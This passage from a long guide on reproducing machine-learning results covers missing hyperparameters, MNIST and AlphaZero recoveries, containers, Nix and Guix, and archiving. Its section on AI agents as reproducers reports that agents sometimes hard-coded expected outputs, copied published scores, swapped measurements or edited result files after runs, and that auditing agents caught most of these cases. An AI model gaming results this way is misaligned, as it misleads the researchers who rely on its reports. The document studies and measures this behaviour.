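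Other papers by the same researchers can fill gaps. The AlphaZero article does not give the size of the replay buffer, the store of past games that training examples are drawn from, so Tian's team took the figure of 500,000 games from the AlphaGo Zero paper. This assumes that DeepMind kept the same setting for both projects. Recording the source of each borrowed value helps, because these values are among the first to question if the result can't be reproduced.

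Later papers can also repeat an old mistake. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is one of the most widely used datasets in machine learning. According to *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), the first paper to mention MNIST gives the size of one part of the source collection as 58,527 digits, when it is actually 58,646. Two later descriptions repeat this error and misname the source files, but they add a useful sentence about how MNIST's creators reduced the test set.

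Code can contain settings that no paper mentions, even when the current version doesn't work. One ICML 2026 paper that Wang and colleagues examined, on a method called HELIX, came with code whose architecture differed from the paper's. An AI agent restored the paper's architecture but kept the released code's batch size and learning rate. An older revision of the repository matched the paper's architecture, and a later attempt using that revision's settings produced errors compatible with the published ones.

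If the authors released a checkpoint, the shapes of its weights give the number and width of the layers. Training programs often save the optimiser's state in the same file so that they can resume after an interruption. In PyTorch this state includes the weight decay, Adam's ε and the learning rate at that point, which may be close to zero if the rate fell during training. It can also include the number of updates. A checkpoint saved after 450,000 updates, from a paper that reports 90 epochs on ImageNet, implies a batch size of 256.

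Logs and learning curves can help recover the learning-rate schedule. Training loss often drops sharply when researchers cut the learning rate, so a published curve can show the timing of cuts that the text leaves out, though only as precisely as the figure can be read.

### Asking the authors

Authors may remember details that are not in any document. Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers, wrote to authors about 50 of them, and received replies about 26.

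| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote and received a reply | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Wrote to every author and received no reply | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Did not contact them | 205 | 139 | 68% |

A reply from a paper's authors predicted success better than anything except how readable Raff found the paper and whether it was mainly theoretical. But replies were not random. Authors who answer may also write clearer papers and keep better records, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to continue. He often wrote because something was unclear, which probably explains why the 50 papers he asked about had a lower success rate (46%) than those he attempted without contacting anyone.

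The gap is still hard to explain by selection alone, because papers by responsive authors would have to be about 20 times as easy to reimplement without help as other papers. More likely, Raff rarely got past an obstacle by himself once he was stuck enough to write to the authors, and their answers often removed it.

Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but he recalls four common problems: unclear notation, a missing step, a loss function given without its gradients, and missing hyperparameters or similar details. An author who still remembers the work can settle any of these in a sentence or two. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false.

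### The price of a search

If five settings are still unknown and each has four plausible values, a full search covers 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations. With three seeds per configuration, that is 3,072 runs. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, estimated that training an agent once to play the video game Pong took ten hours and cost about $5. At those rates, the search would cost about $15,400 and take one machine three and a half years.

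| Approach | Configurations | Runs with three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of five unknown settings | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| All combinations of three, after finding two in documents | 64 | 192 |
| Five unknown settings, changed one at a time | 16 | 48 |
| The same, then all combinations of the two most sensitive | 25 | 75 |

The reader can make the search affordable by first finding which settings affect the score most. They pick a likely value for each of the five settings, then change one setting at a time and record the change in score. With three alternatives per setting, this takes 16 configurations, including the starting point. The reader then tests all 16 combinations of the two settings that changed the score most, seven of which they have already run. At three runs per configuration, the total is 75 runs, or about $375 at Rahtz's price.

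Changing one setting at a time fails when settings depend on each other. If both the learning rate and the batch size are wrong, correcting only one may make the score worse, and the reader will conclude that the starting values were right. Settings known to interact should therefore change together.

Some missing settings can be tested without retraining the network. When AlphaZero searches for a move with several threads, it adds a temporary penalty, called virtual loss, to moves that a thread is already examining. No paper gave its size. Tian's team tested six other values with a trained network by playing each against their default of 1. With a penalty of 0.5, the network won 49% of games, and with the other five values it won between 22% and 37%.

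Three seeds may also be too few to judge a setting. Rahtz reran a job that had worked on a simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and the same hyperparameters succeeded in only one of three copies. If the correct settings work a third of the time, all three seeds will fail 30% of the time, leading the reader to discard those settings. With ten seeds, this happens 2% of the time.

### False matches

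Searching until the published score appears can produce a match with the wrong settings. Suppose the 1,024 configurations give average accuracies spread evenly between 70% and 80%, and the reader accepts any within 0.76 points of the published score. About 156 configurations would pass. The original may be among them, but the reader could not pick it out from the score alone.

The people who checked results for Wang's team had to choose any seeds and repetitions the paper left open before looking at scores. They could not keep tuning a procedure or repeating a valid measurement to get closer to the published value. If a run contained a mistake, they could correct and repeat it, but they had to keep a record of the first run and the reason for replacing it.

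A reader who has to tune missing settings can keep some of the published results as a check, for example by tuning to match one table and then testing the settings on another. A learning curve is also harder to match than a final score, because the results have to agree throughout training. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes a reimplementation of OpenAI's method for training language models on human preferences, with learning curves that closely match those from OpenAI's own code.

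### When a score counts as a match

The acceptance range that Wang's team calculates from five runs predicts where one more score should fall. With x̄ for the average of the five scores and s for their standard deviation, the range is

x̄ ± the larger of t × s × √(1 + 1/5) and 1% of x̄

For five runs and a 95% range, t is 2.776. The 1 under the square root accounts for random variation in the new score, and the 1/5 accounts for uncertainty in the average. A published score inside the range is compatible with the procedure.

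Suppose five runs give accuracies of 76.1%, 76.4%, 75.9%, 76.3% and 76.0%. Their average is 76.14 and their standard deviation is 0.21, so the statistical part of the formula gives 0.63. One per cent of the average is 0.76, which is larger, so the range is 76.14 ± 0.76, or 75.38 to 76.90. A published accuracy of 76.8% is compatible with these runs, but 77.2% is not.

In this example, the published accuracy of 76.8% passes only because of the 1% minimum. Without it, the range would end at 76.77%. The minimum also makes the outcome depend on whether the paper reports accuracy or error. The same five runs average 23.86% error, and 1% of that is only 0.24 points, so the statistical part would apply. The range would then start at 23.23%, and a published error of 23.2%, which is the same result as 76.8% accuracy, would fail.

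Each of the five scores has to be the same kind of number as the published one. If the paper reports the average of three seeds, the reader needs five such averages, or 15 runs, and if it reports the best of ten, the reader needs 50 runs. The test also assumes that the runs followed the original procedure. Runs tuned towards the published score will pass even if their settings differ from the original ones.

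### Handwritten digits from 1989 and 1994

Yadav and Bottou's recovery of MNIST shows how much a careful reader can reconstruct from an incomplete description. The dataset's creators made 60,000 training images and 60,000 test images from digits collected by NIST, the American standards agency, but distributed only 10,000 of the test images. The other 50,000 were lost, along with the program that cropped, shrank and centred the digits.

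The original description of how the MNIST digit dataset was made takes two paragraphs. Yadav and Bottou followed its recipe for selecting digits and got one zero too many and one eight too few. For the image processing, they relied on a resampling method they knew from old code in Lush, a programming system from the same research circle. The method calculates exactly how much of each original pixel falls within each new one.

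Yadav and Bottou's first reconstruction of MNIST behaved very much like the original in machine-learning experiments and would have passed a test based on scores alone, but they could not reliably match its images to the real ones. They then noticed that the lightest zero in each set was the same digit, and adjusted their program until the grey pixels at its edges agreed. This let them pair up most of the digits automatically and study the worst pairs for further clues. For example, their reconstruction contained an extra zero, which was a duplicate that the MNIST creators had removed.

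They made all these adjustments using training images, so the test images remained an independent check. In the final version, half of the reconstructed training images differ from the originals by at most one grey level out of 255 at any pixel. None differ by more than three, except for 147 images that are shifted by one pixel. A small network trained on the original images had an error of 0.82% on the original test set, 0.81% on the reconstruction of the same digits, and 1.08% on the 50,000 recovered digits.

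A reader who followed the description exactly would have failed because of two details. The original program contained a rounding error that left the digits half a pixel off centre on average, and networks trained on correctly centred images do substantially worse on the standard test set. Yadav and Bottou also tried to match a 1.6% error rate that the creators reported in 1998 for a simple network, and succeeded only with batches of five images or fewer, well below modern defaults such as 64.

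Some recoveries require replacing the data. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reimplemented a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten postal codes. The original 7,291 training images appear to be lost, so Karpathy picked the same number of MNIST digits at random and shrank them to the same size. He also had to guess the connections between two layers, which LeCun's team chose not to describe, and the formula for the starting weights, which seemed to be missing its decimal point and perhaps a square root in the digital copy.

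| | Original, 1989 | Karpathy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on 7,291 training images | 10 | 45 |
| Mistakes on 2,007 test images | 102 | 82 |
| Training time | 3 days | 90 seconds |

The gap in test mistakes is small enough that the choice of test images could explain it. The gap in training mistakes is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that the new network fitted its data less closely. One reason could be that Karpathy used ordinary gradient descent instead of the paper's more elaborate optimiser. Because he also used different data and guessed at several details, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

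### AlphaZero without DeepMind's code

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code or trained networks. The papers also omitted details of the replay buffer and the virtual loss, and the value of the constant that balances exploring new moves against following promising ones. Tian and colleagues chose 1.5 for this constant after preliminary experiments, then compared it with two other values in a shortened training run, where 1.5 did best.

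Tian's team also had different hardware, using 2,000 GPUs where AlphaZero generated games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. The team halved AlphaZero's batch size from 4,096 to 2,048 and halved its learning rate, as the linear scaling rule recommends. The change in hardware altered the ratio of new games to training batches, which few readers would think to check. The ratio was about 30 for AlphaZero, 7 for AlphaGo Zero and 13 for ELF OpenGo, and the team found that a ratio far below 10 harmed training.

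Training took 16 days, and the team estimates that the program passed human strength after nine. They had no copy of AlphaZero to play against, so they could compare the two programs only indirectly, and they describe theirs as arguably comparable to DeepMind's.

An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. But Tian's team changed the code while training that version, so they could not reproduce it. The final, documented version won about 60% of its games against the early one. The evidence that the final version is superhuman therefore depends on its games against a network that nobody can retrain.

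### GPT-2 with borrowed settings

OpenAI published the language model GPT-2 in 2019 with its weights but without its training text or much of its training recipe. Karpathy's video lecture *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* (2024) covers the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and takes the missing hyperparameters from the paper on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes another program by Karpathy that trains the model on ten billion tokens from a newer collection of web text.

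Because GPT-2's weights are public, a reader can test the original and the new model on the same questions instead of relying on published scores. *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025) reports such a comparison for a model trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's data. The new model matched the original's accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a passage. It did not match the original on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, or on perplexity over Wikipedia articles.

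A reader who had run only HellaSwag would have concluded that the result was reproduced. The mismatch may come from the training text, which can affect some tests more than others, or from the borrowed hyperparameters.

Matching a published score with a better recipe is different from reproducing the original result. Training the largest GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, according to figures quoted in Willison (2026), and by January 2026 a new model trained for about $73 could exceed GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. That model used newer techniques, so its score gives no evidence about whether OpenAI's original recipe works as described.

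### Eight months on one paper

Rahtz reimplemented a 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind in which an agent learns from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to predict which clip a person would prefer, and the agent trains on its predictions. Rahtz expected the project to take three months of spare time, but it took eight months and about $850 in rented computing.

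Finding mistakes took most of the time. Getting the program to work on even a simple task took four times as long as writing it. One problem, in how the program rescaled rewards and pixel values, took a couple of months to find because the reward predictor's accuracy looked fine. The clue was that giving the network the difference between successive frames helped far more than it should have. Subtracting frames removes the background, which suggested that the problem was in how pixels were rescaled.

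While tidying the finished code, Rahtz found another mistake. The program used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and it switched off different parts for the two clips in a pair when it should have switched off the same parts for both. Correcting this stopped the agent from learning, although the reward predictor's accuracy did not change. The working version had therefore depended on an error that a reader checking only the final result would not have noticed.

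Rahtz mainly advises keeping records, because when each run takes ten hours, it is easy to forget which ideas earlier runs have already ruled out. He kept a log of his hypotheses and the question each run was meant to answer, and he valued a computing service that automatically saved every run's code, command and output.

### AI agents as reproducers

Coding agents can now do much of this work, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do it. The tests differ in how much material the agent receives.

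- *The paper and its repository, without running anything.* Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, used problems that people had reported on the GitHub pages of 1,149 machine-learning papers. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.5, raised at least one problem related to a reported one for about 90% of the papers. It was weaker at finding the exact place in the code. One related problem per paper is a lenient standard, and an agent that lists many suspicions has a better chance of meeting it.
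- *The authors' code and data, ready to run.* CORE-Bench asks questions that an agent can answer only by running a published study's code. In tests by Wang's team, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 62% of 45 studies, with 50% in computer science and 77% in medicine.
- *The paper alone.* PaperBench, from 2025, has experts break each paper into criteria covering code, execution and results. Wang and colleagues note that agents in it often made plans that never became finished experiments.

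The 310 Replica tasks in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), drawn from 100 papers, also give the agent only the paper, but with one of its figures blacked out. The agent has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to run experiments, scaled down where necessary, and draw the missing figure. Hiding the figure keeps the agent from tuning towards it, though the papers are well known and their results may have been in its training data.

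A second agent scores each attempt on five criteria: how closely the figure matches the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how the attempt used its computing budget, and honesty. Falck's team trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion weights, to direct Codex through these tasks. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of tasks like those it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. On those, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

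Faraday uses GPT-5.5 to write its code, so the improvement comes from better decisions about what to run. The scoring agent also uses GPT-5.5, which could bias the comparison. To check this, the team collected 117 rankings from 20 doctorate holders and doctoral students, who also preferred Faraday's work when the scoring agent put it ahead.

### Invented measurements and mistaken refutations

Falck's team found that the stronger commercial agents sometimes wrote the expected output into their code or took shortcuts that made their results look better. Wang and colleagues measured the problem on the 1,029 scores that people had already reproduced, using agents that could see the published scores. A separate auditing agent inspected the code and records behind every matching score. It voided a match if, for example, the original agent had copied the number, replaced the measurement with a different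 one, or chosen among outcomes after seeing them.

| Agent's model | Scores that matched | Voided by Codex | Voided by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |

Codex voided 330 of the 3,473 matches, or 9.5%, and Claude voided half as many. Two people then checked 409 outcomes from eight papers by hand and found 33 invalid. Codex had caught 26 and Claude 20, and each had wrongly flagged a few valid ones. An automatic audit therefore removes most invented measurements but misses some. For the projected epoch times described earlier, the agent had edited its result files after the program finished, and this could be detected only from the execution records.

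Agents also fail to match results that are correct. People had confirmed all 1,029 scores, so when an agent got a different number, the mistake was usually in the rerun or the released code. In one paper, the table reported an average over four distances without labeling it as an average, and an agent added them up and got 60 instead of 15. In another, the released program gave all 10,000 test images the same label. An agent that ran it measured a loss of 8.898, against 2.303 in the paper. With the labels corrected, the loss was 2.288.

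Across the four models, 348 attempts that had ended in a wrong number succeeded when the agents tried again with repaired code and fuller instructions. If the agents had reported their first attempts as refutations, they would have wrongly claimed errors in results that five people had reproduced. The ICML challenge's withdrawn verdict, which had compared running times in different units, was a public example of this mistake. Hugging Face staff read the logs before confirming the challenge's winners, rather than awarding prizes on automated scores alone.

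## Containers and long-lived experiment infrastructure

Anyone who recovers a result has to install old software, find missing settings and repair broken code. If nobody saves that work, the next reader has to repeat it. Researchers can spare later readers this by packaging the software, settings and run records behind a result when they publish it. Many use containers for the software, but a container preserves less than its users often assume.

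### What a container image holds

A container is a program that runs isolated from the rest of the computer, with its own set of files. Those files come from a container image, a fixed copy of a file system. The image for a neural-network experiment typically holds part of an operating system, a version of Python, PyTorch or TensorFlow, CUDA and cuDNN, and the researchers' own code. Docker, the best-known program for building and running images, stores each image as a stack of layers, each of which records the files that one build step added, changed or deleted. Docker also calculates a hash of each layer, a short string that changes if any byte in the layer changes.

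The container borrows everything else from the host, the computer on which it runs.

| Part of the environment | Where it comes from | What can go wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Python, libraries, CUDA, cuDNN | The image | Nothing, if the image survives |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | The host | A new kernel may not run programs from an old image |
| GPU driver | The host | The driver may be too old for the image's version of CUDA |
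| Processor and GPU | The host | An old version of CUDA may not support a new GPU, and different hardware may round differently |
| Files that the program downloads when it runs | The internet | The files may change or disappear |

*Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020) estimates that a Docker image typically works for about a decade, because that is how long kernels stay compatible with it. Neural-network code can stop working sooner, because the image's old version of CUDA may not support a newer GPU. Sometimes a reader has to change the old environment to make it run. For one of the papers that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent could not install a compatible set of vision libraries for its H100 GPUs. The solution was to compile the libraries from source for the newer hardware.

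### Keeping the image or keeping the Dockerfile

Docker builds an image by following the instructions in a text file called a Dockerfile. A typical Dockerfile for a Python program starts from a ready-made base image such as *python:3.13-slim*, uses pip to install a list of required packages and then copies in the program. The name *python:3.13-slim* is a tag, which the image's maintainers can move to a newer version. Pip installs the newest package versions that the list allows. Building from the same Dockerfile a year later can therefore produce a different image.

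Researchers often treat the Dockerfile and the image as interchangeable. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, reviewed publications that discuss Docker and found contradictory claims, few of them supported by evidence. A 2021 psychology paper, for example, stated that using Docker "guarantees full computational reproducibility" and that authors could share either the Dockerfile or the image.

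Malka's team reran 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 3,836 of them (72%) still produced an image. For 1,096 builds, the team could compare the packages in the new image with those in the original.

| What the old and new images had in common | Images | Share of 1,096 |
|---|---|---|
| The same packages, in any version | 573 | 52% |
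| The same major versions (the 2 in 2.3.1) | 406 | 37% |
| The same major and minor versions (the 2.3 in 2.3.1) | 271 | 25% |
| Exactly the same versions | 70 | 6% |

In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. If the 1,096 images are typical, a reader with only the Dockerfile had about a 5% chance (72% of 6.4%) of recovering the original package versions.

Keeping the image avoids this problem only if the image remains available. Malka's team found the addresses of 3,620 original images that developers had uploaded to registries, the online services that store images. By the time of the study, 2,079 of the images (57%) were inaccessible. Many of these were probably routine builds that nobody intended to keep, so the loss rate for images that accompany papers could be lower. But rarely used research images may also be at risk because, according to a 2023 paper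 in the team's review, Docker Hub, the main public registry, removes images that nobody downloads for long periods.

Pinning versions, which means naming an exact version of every package and base image, is commonly recommended but helped less than expected in the same study. The violations of recommended practice that the team checked, including missing version numbers, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether a build still worked. Expert-maintained Dockerfiles for Docker's official images did better, with 106 of 121 (88%) still building.

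One reason may be that authors often pin only the packages they name. In an example from *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026), the Dockerfile specifies version 3.0.0 of Flask, a Python web library, and two successive builds match exactly. However, it does not pin the packages Flask depends on, so the same Dockerfile could install newer versions of them next year. Installing from a complete *pip freeze* list would prevent this.

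Solarin also measured how often two consecutive builds of the same Dockerfile give identical images. Of 2,000 popular GitHub projects, 1,123 produced an image, and only 30 of these (2.7%) gave two images that matched byte for byte. Standardising the timestamps produced another 209 matches. The remaining images differed in details such as system logs, leftover download files and compiled programs. Byte-for-byte comparison is the simplest way to prove that an image came from a particular Dockerfile, but for most projects it fails even when the differences, such as a date in a log, would not change a network's accuracy.

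Authors can avoid most of these problems by keeping the built image as well as the Dockerfile. A digest, which is a hash of the image, identifies it better than a tag because a digest can't be reassigned to different contents. Authors can also use Docker to export the image as a single file and deposit it in an archive.

Guilloteau, Waehren and Ciorba (2025) found in *Longitudinal Study of Software Environments Produced by Dockerfiles from Research Artifacts* that 76.6% of the artifacts from five computer-systems conferences in 2023 used no container and 20.1% used Docker.

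### Nix and Guix

Nix and Guix are package managers that rebuild old software far more reliably than a Dockerfile does. In Nix, the recipe for each package lists the source code and its hash, the build steps and every other package that the build needs. Nix puts a hash of all these inputs in the name of the folder that holds the finished package. Changing any input, even a compiler several dependencies back, changes the folder name, so different versions can exist side by side. Nix also builds each package in an isolated environment, so a build cannot use a program its recipe does not list.

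A user returns to an old environment by selecting an old revision of the whole package collection. This fixes the versions of Python, the numerical libraries and the compilers together, whereas a pip list covers only Python packages.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 Nix packages from 17 snapshots of the collection taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% still built. Depending on the snapshot, between 69% and 91% were byte-for-byte identical to the original files, and the share rose over time. Dates that the build process wrote into the files accounted for about 15% of the mismatches.

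| Study | What the researchers rebuilt | Age | Still built | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malka and colleagues, 2026 | 5,298 Docker images | Under two years | 72% | File contents matched in four images |
| Solarin | Docker images from 2,000 projects | None (two successive builds) | 56% | 2.7% of those that built |
| Malka and colleagues, 2025 | 709,816 Nix packages | One to seven years | Over 99% | 69% to 91% |

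The units differ, because an image contains many packages. If each of 100 packages independently had a 91% chance of being identical, all 100 would match in fewer than one case in 10,000. But a package that differs only in a build date still has the right version and the same code, which is usually enough to reproduce a result.

Two other studies support the finding that old Nix packages still build. *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024) reports rebuilding 99.94% of the packages from a six-year-old revision, and *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (2026) reports that nearly all of 1.3 million builds from 2015 to 2024 succeeded.

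For the Nix figures, Malka's team took each package's source code and dependencies from the Nix project's own online store. The test therefore shows that old recipes still work when their inputs are available, but not that the inputs would be available without that store.

Guix is a similar system that began in 2012. Its *time-machine* command takes the identifier of an old revision and installs the software as that revision defined it. According to *Reproducibility and Performance* (2022), this produces the same binary files, down to the C library on which nearly all other programs depend. But Guix's developers write in *Adventures on the quest for long-term reproducible deployment* that users who tried to go back five years were bound to run into problems.

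Guix is harder to use for neural-network research because CUDA is proprietary and Guix's main collection contains only free software. Software from outside the collection lacks the same guarantees. *Reproducible container solutions for codes and workflows in materials science* (2025) describes using Guix to build images for Apptainer, a container program common on scientific computing clusters, and using other tools for the few programs that could not be packaged in Guix. The images built with other tools are larger and less reproducible. Nix can also produce images that Docker runs, so researchers can give readers both an image that works immediately and a recipe for rebuilding it. With either Guix or Nix, the kernel, the driver and the GPU still come from the host.

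### What a lasting record contains

Even a perfectly preserved environment does not show which command produced a number or how many other runs the authors tried. When Wang's team had people reproduce published scores, each score had to be linked to the starting version of the code, any edits, the environment and hardware, the settings and seeds, the raw output, and the procedure for computing the score from that output. Authors can keep the same information for their own results, along with the logs of runs they did not report.

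If a paper's second table gives ResNet-50 an ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%, the record for that cell could look like this (all values are invented, and the hashes are shortened).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published number | 76.2%, the average of three runs (76.0%, 76.2%, 76.4%) |
| Code | Git commit 4e1d0a7, with no unsaved edits |
| Image | Digest 9c41f2, with a copy in an archive |
| Host | Linux 5.4, NVIDIA driver 470.57, eight V100 GPUs |
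| Data | 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images; hash of the full file list 51be08 |
| Resolved configuration | *config.json*: batch size 256 (32 on each GPU), 90 epochs, 450,360 updates, learning rate 0.1 with tenfold cuts after epochs 30, 60 and 80, and every other setting, including defaults |
| Seeds | 11, 12 and 13 |
| Selection | Three learning rates, compared on 50,000 images held out of the training data; final runs on all training images; last checkpoint |
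| Logs | Seven runs: three for tuning, one that crashed, three reported |
| Checkpoints | Final weights of the three reported runs, with hashes |
| Evaluation | Resize to 256 pixels, one central crop of 224 pixels |
| Launcher | *table2_row3.sh* tests the saved weights and prints 76.2%; with the option *train*, it repeats the training first |

The resolved configuration is the complete list of settings after the program has filled in its defaults. A file with only the values the authors typed would omit settings such as Adam's ε. Having the program write the list at the start of each run also prevents mistakes in copying settings into a paper by hand. The record identifies the data by a hash because authors often have no right to redistribute a dataset. A reader who obtains the images elsewhere can calculate the same hash and check whether any file differs.

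The logs help a reader locate the cause of a failed reproduction. Suppose the reader retrains the network and gets 75.3%. If the loss differs from the original log at the first update, the likely causes are the data, the starting weights or the architecture. If the losses match closely until epoch 30 and then diverge, the reader should check the cut in the learning rate. If they drift apart slowly from the beginning, rounding differences are a plausible cause. If the saved weights still give 76.2% when tested, the evaluation code is probably correct and the fault is in the training.

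Logs of the discarded runs show how the authors chose the reported result. In the example, the logs show that the authors compared only three learning rates and discarded one run because it crashed, not because its result was unfavourable. The log can also show what caused a crash, which the authors' summary might omit.

Authors can keep such a record in ordinary text files. Specialised tools can make the work easier, but they add software that can break. Fostiropoulos and colleagues found that code repositories combining several experiment frameworks, such as one for tuning and another for configuration, were less likely to be reproduced successfully (r = −0.20). The correlation is weak, and such projects may also be more complicated in other ways.

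### Evidence that packaging helps

Wang's team tested a package of this kind with ReproBridge, a system in which AI agents turn a paper and its code into a "refined reproducible artifact". The package contains repaired code, instructions for setting up the environment, launchers for the experiments, and a guide that explains the settings and repairs. The agents write down what they intend to measure before they run anything, then run the experiments, record each change and its reason, and test the finished package in a clean session. Separate agents review the plans, the run records and the package.

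The team then gave new agents either the original code or the package and asked them to reproduce the 1,029 scores that people had confirmed. The agents could use eight GPUs. The table shows averages over three rounds, and the costs cover the language model but not the GPUs.

| Agent's model | Success with original code | Success with package | Cost with original code | Cost with package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
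| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | $3,165 | $2,512 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | $1,726 | $1,317 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | $3,480 | $2,865 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | $392 | $326 |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% | | |

The weaker agents gained most, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 to 3.9 percentage points. In the first round, 813 failed attempts became successes with the package. Of these, 348 had produced a wrong number and 210 had never run. The other 255 had matched the published score, but the audit had voided them for reasons such as copying that score. Agents may have taken fewer shortcuts because they now had a working procedure to follow.

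The package also saved search time. For one paper, Opus 5 had searched 6,377 lines of Python for measurement code that the authors had never released. The package included new measurement code and a launcher for it, and a fresh session completed the task.

To find out which parts mattered, Wang's team removed them one at a time and tested Sonnet 5 on 287 scores from 12 papers. They also removed descriptions of the missing part from the other files, so that the agent could not rebuild it from them. For comparison, they gave agents the working folder that another agent had left after a normal attempt, without the result files.

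| What the agent received | Success |
|---|---|
| Original code | 73.9% |
| Another agent's working folder | 81.2% |
| Full package | 93.0% |
| Package without the repaired code | 87.8% |
| Package without the environment setup | 88.5% |
| Package without the guide | 89.2% |
| Package without the launchers | 89.9% |

Removing the code or the environment lowered success the most, but the ranking of the four parts is uncertain because the largest and smallest losses differ by only 2.1 points, or about six scores out of 287, and the team ran this test only once. Removing any one part lost at most 5.2 of the 19.1 points gained, so the remaining parts evidently make up for much of what is missing. Even the untidy working folder raised success by more than seven points, which suggests that authors would help readers considerably by releasing their scripts and logs as they are.

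Packaging did not always help. In the first round, 136 attempts that had succeeded with the original code failed with the package, 64 of them in two papers. A package can also preserve a wrong assumption that every later user then repeats. The experiment included only results that people had already reproduced, so the 92.6% is not a rate for published papers in general. All the attempts took place soon after the agents built the packages, and nobody has tested whether such a package still works after five years.

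The replication study of 22 highly cited papers described earlier seems to suggest otherwise. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, found that the quality of code documentation did not matter as long as authors shared the code. Four of the studies did not specify their random seeds, and three did not make clear which version of the code they had used, yet the team reproduced all of these at least in part. The team failed, however, to reproduce any of the five studies whose dataset did not match the version online, or any of the four that did not say how they split the data into training and test sets.

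The finding about code documentation rests on very little evidence. Most faults in shared code can appear only in studies that shared code, and the team failed on only one of those seven, which is too few to show whether good documentation made a difference. The team counted a study as a partial success if a single experiment supported the original conclusion, whereas Wang's agents had to match each score numerically. Documentation probably matters more for reproducing exact numbers than for reproducing general conclusions.

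In both studies, the code was the most valuable thing to share. Wang's agents reproduced about three-quarters of the scores with only the original code, and packaging added another 16 points. Gundersen's team traced some failures to datasets and data splits, which is a reason to keep data hashes and split files in the record too.

### Platforms that close and archives that remain

A record is only as durable as the place that stores it. Platforms for running experiments can close, just as Papers with Code did.

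*Enabling End-To-End Machine Learning Replicability* (Gardner, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the MOOC Replication Framework (MORF), a platform for research on massive open online courses. Student records are private, so researchers could not download them. Instead they sent MORF a container image with their experiment, and the platform ran it on data from more than 270 courses. The images stayed in an online Docker repository, and the settings and control scripts went to Zenodo, a research archive run by CERN.

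The MORF project appeared to be abandoned by 2024, according to Raff and colleagues. Its design protected the software well, but experiments also needed the platform's private data and somebody to run its computers. Without these, a container image and a settings file are not enough to reproduce the result. Researchers who record their runs on a commercial tracking website depend on its owner in a similar way, unless they also export the logs as plain files.

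Archives reduce the risk because they exist to preserve files. Zenodo gives each deposit a Digital Object Identifier (DOI), a permanent reference that still leads to the deposit if its web address changes. It accepts any type of file, so authors can deposit container images, checkpoints and logs as well as code.

Software Heritage is an archive for source code. In early 2024 it held more than 17 billion source files from over 250 million projects, according to *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (Courtès, Sample and colleagues, 2024). It calculates an identifier for each file, folder and saved version from its contents. For Git projects, these identifiers are compatible with Git's own, so a reader who knows only the commit from a paper can look for the code even if the original website has closed. Authors can ask Software Heritage to copy a repository immediately,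 which is worth doing on the day of publication because the automatic copy may come more than a year later.

If a package's original download address fails, Guix looks for the source code in the Software Heritage archive and checks its hash before building. Many packages come as compressed files, which Software Heritage unpacks, and simply repacking the contents gives a file with a different hash. The developers wrote Disarchive to record how the original file was compressed and rebuild it byte for byte. It could process 97.3% of 41,521 such files.

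Courtès and colleagues found 94% of the source code for current Guix packages in the archive, and 85% of the code that Guix had used over the previous five years. The gaps matter because an environment needs every one of its packages. Suppose 5% of the original download addresses no longer work and the archive lacks 15% of the sources. If the two problems are independent, 0.75% of packages are unavailable, and an environment with 100 packages has a 53% chance of missing at least one. Prebuilt packages can replace the missing ones for as long as someone stores them.

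### Storage, upkeep and frozen bugs

One objection to keeping complete records is the storage they need. In the ResNet-50 example, the final weights from all three runs take only about 0.3 gigabytes, at 102 megabytes each, and the logs take less. Keeping all 90 checkpoints from each run, with the optimiser's state, would take about 55 gigabytes. Large language models need far more storage. For a model with seven billion weights, trained with Adam in standard precision, each checkpoint from which training can resume takes about 84 gigabytes, so 100 checkpoints take 8.4 terabytes. A reasonable compromise is to keep every log, the final weights and a few intermediate checkpoints.

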